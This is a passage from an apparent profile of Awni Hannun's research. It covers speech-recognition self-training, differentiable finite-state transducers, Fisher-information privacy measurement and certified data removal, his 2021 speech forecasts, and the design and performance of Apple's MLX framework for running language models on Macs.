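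The high cost of transcripts compared with recordings motivated the third paper, *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Kahn, Lee and Hannun, 2019). The researchers trained a network on 100 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio, used it to transcribe a much larger untranscribed collection, and trained again, treating those guesses as correct. Before self-training, and without a separate language model, the network had word error rates of 14.9 percent on clear test speech and 40.0 percent on harder test speech. Kahn, Lee and Hannun report "substantial improvements" from the extra audio, with further gains from filtering out typical mistakes and combining several networks' guesses.

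This is a surprising result, since the network appears to be learning from itself. It may work partly because the filter removes many of the bad guesses and a language model can supply knowledge of words that the first network lacked. Hannun later compared the technique to "a free lunch" and considered why it works an open question.

### Training with graphs

Conventional recognizers had long used weighted finite-state transducers to join the acoustic model, the dictionary and the language model. A transducer is a graph of states connected by arrows, each with an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight. Following arrows from a start state to a finishing state turns one string into another. Deep Speech had dropped most of that machinery. Hannun, Pratap and colleagues (2020) brought the graphs back as part of training in *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers*.

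The earlier example of CTC, with three frames and the transcript "a", fits in a graph of three states. The path starts at state 0 and must finish at state 1 or 2, and a dash again marks a blank:

| From state | Symbol for the frame | To state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 0 | a | 1 |
| 1 | a | 1 |
| 1 | – | 2 |
| 2 | – | 2 |

The path "a – –" goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and stays there, so the graph accepts it. The graph rejects "a – a" because no arrow for "a" leaves state 2, and it rejects "– – –" because that path never leaves state 0. The remaining six paths are the ones CTC collapses to "a".

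A second graph represents the audio. It has four states in a row, with two arrows between each pair of neighbors, one for "a" with weight log 0.6 and one for the blank with weight log 0.4. An operation called intersection keeps only the paths that both graphs accept. If $A$ is the result, $Z$ is the audio graph alone, and $s(p)$ is the sum of the weights along a path $p$, then

$$\log P(Y \mid X) = \log \sum_{p \in A} e^{s(p)} - \log \sum_{p \in Z} e^{s(p)}$$

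The first sum is 0.792 and the second is 1, so the penalty is 0.23, the same as before.

A researcher can now change the training method by editing a graph, whereas previously each variant needed its own carefully written program. Removing the arrow from state 1 back to itself gives a "spike" version of CTC, in which a letter lasts exactly one frame. Only three paths remain, and the probability of "a" falls to 0.288. If a letter may last one or two frames, the probability is 0.576. Removing blanks and adding weights for pairs of neighboring letters gives ASG, an earlier training method of Collobert's. Hannun's software computes the derivatives for any of these variants, including those for weights inside the graphs. It can also sum over every way of splitting a word into pieces, such as "th" and "e" or "t" and "he", so that training doesn't depend on one fixed split.

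The experiments demonstrated this flexibility but did not show that it made better recognizers. On a handwriting test, letter-pair weights cut the character error rate from 18.2 to 9.4 percent when the method had no blank symbol. With an optional blank, the rate was 6.4 percent with or without those weights. The team also built a network layer from transducers. It had 2,048 weights and gave an error rate of 19.5 percent, while an ordinary convolution in its place had 79,000 weights and gave 20.7 percent. However, both networks predicted word pieces and had far higher error rates than the simpler networks that predicted letters.

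### Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

Hannun also researched privacy at Facebook, usually with Laurens van der Maaten and often with Chuan Guo. A trained model contains traces of its training data, so someone who has the model may be able to infer facts about people in that data. In *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021), Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten proposed a way to calculate how much a model reveals about each person. The paper won the best paper award at UAI 2021, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. In the acknowledgments, they credit Mark Tygert with "essential contributions to the ideas".

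The method applies when the trainer adds random noise to a model before releasing it. Let $D$ be the training data, $h$ the released model and $p(h \mid D)$ the probability density of releasing $h$ given those data. The Fisher information is

$$\mathcal{I}_h(D) = -\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\nabla_D^2 \log p(h \mid D)\right]$$

It is large when a small change in the data would noticeably alter which models are likely to come out. It is a grid of numbers, one for each pair of data values, and the authors summarize it by its largest singular value, which corresponds to the most exposed combination of values. A model has a Fisher information loss of $\eta$ if that value is at most $\eta^2$. The Cramér–Rao bound, a classical theorem of statistics, then limits any unbiased estimate $\hat{z}$ of a data value $z$:

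$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{z}) \ge \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

A simple example is a "model" that consists of the average age of 100 people plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 years. Changing one person's age by a year moves the average by 0.01 years, so $\eta$ is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. Under the bound, an attacker's estimate of that age must have a standard deviation of at least ten years, even if the attacker knows the other 99 ages. If the trainer releases the average four times with fresh noise, $\eta$ doubles and the minimum drops to five years.

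The bound applies only to unbiased estimates, which are right on average whatever the true value is, but real attackers can use biased ones. Someone who knows that the 100 people are all students could guess 20 every time and usually be close, without looking at the model. Hannun and his coauthors acknowledge that outside knowledge may break the assumption, and that when an attacker estimates many values at once, a biased method can have a smaller total error than the bound suggests. The bound also requires a smooth noise distribution. Assuming that the attacker knows everybody else's data is cautious, since an attacker who knows less can't do better.

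The standard alternative, differential privacy, guarantees in advance that adding or removing any one person's data will hardly change the result. It covers the worst case and does not distinguish between people. Fisher information loss depends on the actual data and can show who is most exposed. In tests on pictures of digits, typical 1s were the least exposed and oddly written digits the most. The team also attacked a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to try to infer a patient's gene variant. With enough noise to bring the average $\eta$ to about 0.001, the attacks stopped working and the predictions got only slightly worse.

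A further algorithm retrains the model several times and gives less weight to the most exposed people until everyone has the same $\eta$. This can raise the average exposure, which went from 0.040 to 0.047 for one digit classifier. All the experiments used linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than the networks behind speech recognition. Hannun and his coauthors left such networks for later work.

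People may also ask a company to delete their data after it has been used to train a model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Tom Goldstein, Hannun and van der Maaten defined "certified removal" as a guarantee that nobody can distinguish the altered model from one that was never trained on the data. They gave a method for certain linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), by other researchers, develops a version of the guarantee that holds for most datasets instead of all of them.

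### Two essays from 2021

Hannun's last two listed pieces from this period are more speculative. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) is a position paper on why AI researchers should take ideas from evolution seriously. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) is easier to check because it is a set of predictions with dates. Hannun borrowed the format from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who made his forecasts public so that others could hold him to them. Hannun expected many of his own predictions to be wrong and called the more controversial ones an "optimistic wishlist".

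Hannun predicted that most speech recognition would run on people's own devices, for privacy, speed and reliability, and that recognizers would adapt to individual users. He also expected software to do 99 percent of commercial transcription, with people handling the difficult parts. To fit models onto small devices, he favored sparsity, which means setting most weights to zero, over quantization, because going from eight bits per weight to one could shrink a model by at most a factor of eight.

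His forecast that pretrained models would become standard in speech recognition has held up well. A pretrained network learns from large amounts of unlabeled data before it learns from labeled examples. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tests nine general-purpose models on transcribing long videos in six languages. These are large language models that also accept sound and pictures, and developers build such models by pretraining them.

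Hannun also predicted that by 2030 researchers would stop publishing papers whose main result is a better word error rate on a standard test. That is half right so far. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of record results, describes the Open ASR Leaderboard as a response to short English tests that had become too easy. In *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), Srivastav and colleagues agree with Hannun that word error rate alone is not enough, but their leaderboard still ranks systems by it, alongside speed. By March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 models from 26 organizations. The competition has moved to harder and more varied recordings and shows little sign of ending.

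Hannun's third prediction was that recognizers would pass on a graph of possible transcripts with a weight for each, much like the graphs in his transducer work, instead of plain text. *Omnilingual-MsASR* calls for output that is richer than plain text because it includes who spoke and when, but this output is a single structured transcript, not a graph of alternatives. A model that takes in sound directly may have less use for such a graph, because no separate program has to interpret the recognizer's uncertainty.

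Hannun's least accurate forecast so far is probably that voice assistants would improve "incrementally, not fundamentally" before 2030. He seems to have been right that language understanding was the bottleneck, but he didn't expect language models to improve it so quickly.

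## MLX and language models on Apple computers

Apple released MLX in December 2023, two years after Hannun predicted that most speech recognition would move onto people's own devices. Its MIT license lets anyone reuse the code for free, even in commercial products. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, writes that MLX first appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November, so the code may have been online shortly before the announcement.

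### Who made MLX

On the main page of Apple's *MLX*, the developers credit the initial version to Hannun, Jagrit Digani, Angelos Katharopoulos and Ronan Collobert "with equal contribution". Collobert had already written seven speech papers with Hannun at Facebook. A contributor to *New ML framework from Apple called MLX* described Hannun as the project lead, while Willison called him a "core developer".

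These descriptions are compatible, because four people can build a program in equal shares while one of them runs the project. The developers ask researchers who cite MLX to list Hannun first, and the list isn't alphabetical. This hints that he had a leading role, but it is weak evidence compared with an explicit statement that the four contributed equally. Hannun certainly helped represent MLX in public. He presented it in *Get started with MLX for Apple silicon*, a talk for Apple's developer conference in June 2025.

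He also continued to do some research. His Hugging Face profile lists two papers from this period, dated November 2023 and February 2024. The first is about pruning a language model, or removing its less useful parts, when there is little data for its intended task. The second is about small models that specialize in one field. Both are about getting good results from models that need little computing power to run.

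### How MLX works

Most computers used for machine learning have a separate graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory. A program has to copy its arrays there before the GPU can use them, and a model too big for the GPU's memory won't fit even if the rest of the computer has plenty to spare. On Apple's chips the main processor (CPU) and the GPU share one pool. MLX therefore attaches the choice of processor to each operation instead of to the data:

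```python
import mlx.core as mx

prices = mx.array([2.0, 3.0, 5.0])
counts = mx.array([10.0, 4.0, 1.0])

total = mx.sum(prices * counts, stream=mx.gpu)
highest = mx.max(prices, stream=mx.cpu)

print(total)    # 37
```

Both processors use `prices` here without copying it. The two operations can run at the same time because neither depends on the other's result.

MLX also delays arithmetic until the program needs the result. The line that defines `total` only records which operations to do and in what order, and MLX computes the sum when `print` runs. The program never prints `highest`, so MLX never calculates it. This "lazy" evaluation avoids unneeded work and lets MLX rearrange a calculation before starting it. Programmers have to account for the delay when they time their code, because a line that seems to finish instantly may not have done its arithmetic yet.

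The third main feature is the function transformation, which takes one function and returns another. The most important is `mx.grad`, which returns a function's derivative:

```python
def loss(w):
    return (3 * w - 6) ** 2

slope = mx.grad(loss)

w = mx.array(1.0)
w = w - 0.05 * slope(w)    # w is now 1.9
```

At $w = 1$ the loss is 9 and the slope is −18. One training step of size 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.9, where the loss is 0.09. Hannun's transducer software at Facebook had also calculated derivatives automatically, for graphs. Transformations also combine, so applying `mx.grad` twice gives the second derivative.

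Another transformation, `mx.compile`, makes functions faster. Suppose a program multiplies an array by one number, adds another, and replaces negative results with zero. If these steps run separately, each one reads the array from memory and writes it back. Compiling merges them into one GPU program that reads and writes the array only once.

MLX's contribution was to combine these existing ideas in a design built around shared memory, with commands familiar enough that researchers could switch easily. PyTorch and JAX, two older frameworks, already calculated derivatives automatically, and JAX also has function transformations. In his talk, Hannun showed the same small network written in MLX and PyTorch side by side, and only two small details differed. MLX has since gained a version for Linux computers with NVIDIA GPUs.

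### Why memory limits the speed of a language model

MLX LM is the package most people would use to run a language model with MLX. According to Apple's *MLX LM*, one command can fetch and run any of thousands of models from Hugging Face. The package can also quantize models and fine-tune them (train them further on a user's own examples).

Fine-tuning all of a large model takes a lot of memory, so MLX LM offers a "low-rank" method as well. It freezes a layer's grid of weights $W$ and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin grids:

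$$W' = W + AB$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights. If $A$ is 4,096 by 8 and $B$ is 8 by 4,096, the correction has only 65,536.

Simple arithmetic gives a good idea of which models a computer can run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, too much for almost any laptop. At 4 bits it takes a quarter of that:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 4}{8} = 35 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 35 \text{ GB}$$

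Size also limits speed. A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory again, because they are too large to fit in the small, fast memory inside the processor. The number of tokens per second therefore can't exceed the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read each second) divided by the size of the model.

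In December 2024 Hannun reported that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ran at roughly 10 tokens a second on a laptop with an M3 Max chip and 64 GB of memory. Apple lists a memory bandwidth of 400 GB a second for that version of the chip, so the ceiling is 400/35, or about 11.4 tokens a second.

The real ceiling is a little lower, because 4-bit storage takes slightly more than 4 bits. MLX divides the weights into groups, usually of 64, and stores each weight as a whole number $q$ from 0 to 15. Each group also has a scale $s$ and an offset $b$, from which MLX recovers an approximate weight:

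$$w \approx s\,q + b$$

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the scale is 0.75/15 = 0.05 and the offset is −0.30. MLX stores a weight of 0.12 as 8 and converts it back to 0.10. The scale and offset take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight. This brings the model to about 39 GB and lowers the maximum speed to just over 10 tokens a second.

Hannun's figure was rounded, but it suggests that MLX was using nearly all of the available bandwidth. Better code could hardly have made this model much faster on that laptop, except through techniques such as guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass. Otherwise, a big improvement would need faster memory, fewer bits per weight, or a model that doesn't use all its weights for every token.

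Many of the largest open-weight models now use a "mixture of experts", which divides many of the model's weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. All the weights still have to fit in memory, but the chip reads only a fraction of them at a time. In 2021 Hannun favored sparsity over quantization for fitting models onto small devices. The biggest models on Macs now rely on both, although this kind of sparsity skips weights instead of setting them to zero.

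### Hannun's demonstrations

Much of what Hannun has published about MLX since 2024 is short posts on how fast a new model ran on a particular machine. In January 2025 Willison (2025) recommended Hannun's instructions for running DeepSeek R1 or V3, two Chinese open-weight models, on several Macs at once. Each model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 340 GB at 4 bits each, and no single Mac then had more than 192 GB of memory. The next month Willison wrote that another of Hannun's posts had finally convinced him to build an MLX plugin for his language-model software.

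In November 2025, Hannun reported running Kimi K2 Thinking at 15 tokens a second on two Mac Studio desktops with M3 Ultra chips. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per weight, it needs at least 500 GB of memory. Half of that would leave no working room on a 256 GB machine, so both computers must have been the 512 GB version. Each cost about $9,500 when Apple introduced that version earlier in the year.

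That is a lot of money for one user's chatbot, though far less than a data center costs. The run showed that two desktop computers could hold a model of this size and produce text faster than most people read. But a "thinking" model writes out long reasoning before its answer, so the user may still wait a long time. At 15 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than three minutes.

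A single speed figure also omits how long the computer takes to read a long prompt, how much it slows down as the conversation grows, and how well it handles several users at once. In independent comparisons of software for Apple chips, MLX generated text fastest, but the rival package MLC-LLM was better equipped to handle many requests together without extra setup. Hannun's demonstrations, with one user and one stream of text, were therefore close to MLX's best case.

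A model can also produce fluent text at a good speed without working properly. To bring a model to MLX LM, someone usually has to rewrite its code from Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of models. Hugging Face's April 2026 article on using AI agents for this work describes errors in how a model tracks word positions, which can produce text that looks fine at first but gets worse as it grows longer. Another common mistake leaves some numbers at 32 bits, which makes the model much slower without any error message.

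### Apple's results on clustered Macs

Apple published more systematic measurements in October 2026. Its engineers tested three models with prompts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, and measured the wait for the first token and the speed of writing after that. The wait usually depends on how fast the chip can calculate, because it can use each weight on many tokens at once while reading the prompt. When writing, the chip uses each weight on only one token before fetching the next weight, so its speed usually depends on how fast it can read from memory.

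Apple compared its new M5 Ultra chip with the M3 Ultra. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast, thanks to new circuits for multiplying matrices, and generated later tokens 1.6 times as fast. Memory bandwidth rose from 819 GB to 1.2 TB a second, a factor of about 1.5, which explains most of the speedup for later tokens but perhaps not all of it. Peak power use also rose, from about 200 to 300 watts.

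The largest of the three, Muse Spark Open, needs about 493 GB even in a 4-bit format, and the working data for a conversation would bring the total above the 512 GB of memory in a single Mac Studio. The simplest way to split such a model between two computers is a pipeline. The first computer runs the first half of the layers and sends its result to the second, which runs the rest. Each computer waits while the other works, so a pipeline provides more memory but doesn't generate a single stream of text any faster.

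The alternative, tensor parallelism, splits every layer. With two computers, each holds half of the layer's weights and multiplies them by the matching half of the input:

$$Wx = W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2$$

The computers work at the same time, then add their partial results with an operation that MLX calls `all_sum`. They have to exchange numbers this way many times for each token. At 36 tokens a second, each token takes about 28 milliseconds. If a model had 60 layers and needed two sums in each, that would leave less than a quarter of a millisecond for each sum and the calculation before it. Apple therefore uses RDMA, which lets one computer read and write another's memory directly, without the usual network delays.

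The bandwidth calculation roughly estimates how much speed a cluster loses. The table assumes 4.5 bits per weight for the first two models and uses the total size Apple gives for the third.

| Run | Weights used per token | Data read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second | Reported, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B on one M3 Max | 70 billion | 39 GB | 10 | about 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking on two M3 Ultras, if they took turns | 32 billion | 18 GB | 45 | 15 |
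| Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultras, working together | 42 billion | 25 GB | 190 | over 36 |

The Llama run reached its maximum possible speed, while the four-Mac cluster reached about a fifth of its own. Communication between the Macs, choosing the experts and rereading the stored conversation probably account for much of the gap. Four Macs are a practical way to get enough memory for a huge model, but they use their combined bandwidth much less efficiently than one Mac running a model that fits in its memory.

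### Who uses MLX

LM Studio, a popular app for running language models on personal computers, was using MLX by the time of Hannun's 2025 talk. Ollama, another popular app for this, announced a preview version built on MLX on 30 March 2026, according to the article *MLX* (2026). This was a significant endorsement because Ollama had relied on llama.cpp, a rival engine that runs on many kinds of hardware. PyTorch's developers have also added MLX to ExecuTorch, their software for running models on users' devices, though they call the feature experimental.

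Hugging Face has hired people to work on MLX. In September 2026 the company announced that Jun Kim, who created and maintains oMLX, a program for running models with MLX, had joined it and would continue contributing to MLX. MLX now has paid developers outside Apple, so it depends less on the small team that nearly left in 2025.

The company's April article addressed a different problem, the shortage of people to check new code. AI agents had made it so easy to propose changes to Transformers that proposals rose tenfold, while the number of maintainers stayed about the same. Hugging Face responded with written instructions, nearly 15,000 words long with supporting files, for agents to follow when adapting a model for MLX LM. To develop them, a staff member deleted the existing MLX version of the GLM 4.7 model, had Anthropic's Claude write a new one, and compared the two.

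The agent compares its version with the original layer by layer, and a separate non-AI test program checks the results. People still decide whether to accept the code. A 4 percent difference between the two versions' raw scores, for example, might be harmless for one model and a sign of a bug in another.

Hannun is one of the article's listed authors, but it is unclear how much of this work he did himself. He may have advised on what MLX's reviewers expect, though that is a guess.

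Perplexity, an AI search company, chose not to use MLX for its Lily engine, which runs one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with GPU code that its engineers wrote by hand for that model's exact dimensions. Lily does not use PyTorch to run the model either, according to Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open-Sources Lily Inference Engine*. This approach makes sense for a company that has settled on one model, because its engineers can tune every step. But a new model with a different structure might require redoing much of that work, whereas MLX users can often download a converted copy within days. MLX also allows some of the same tuning, since programmers can add their own GPU code.

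Lily is also part of a product that uses local models to assist larger ones. MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026) describes a system in which the cloud handles the hardest reasoning and planning, and the Mac handles steps that involve sensitive information. A "Privacy Gate" on the Mac checks material before it goes to the cloud. The Mac does less in this system than it would if it ran the whole task, which is probably more realistic for most people because they don't own several Mac Studios.

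### Hannun's views on local models and AI risk

Hannun has argued for local models mostly on practical grounds, as he did in his 2021 forecast for speech recognition. In his 2025 talk he stressed that users could customize models on their own Macs, and he praised the volunteers who upload new models for MLX every day. He also said that lower precision often gives "the same or almost as good quality". He was promoting his employer's software and, indirectly, its computers, so the talk is better evidence of what MLX can do than of how local models compare with cloud services.

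He has been similarly optimistic about AI in general. He told AI Fund that it is "like a Swiss Army knife for everything when used correctly", and that solving problems with it takes much less specialist knowledge than with traditional software. "When used correctly" is about usefulness and is too brief to count as a comment on safety.

Hannun does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI or on how governments should regulate it. Readers can't infer his views from his technical work, because people who build tools for open-weight models disagree widely about both.
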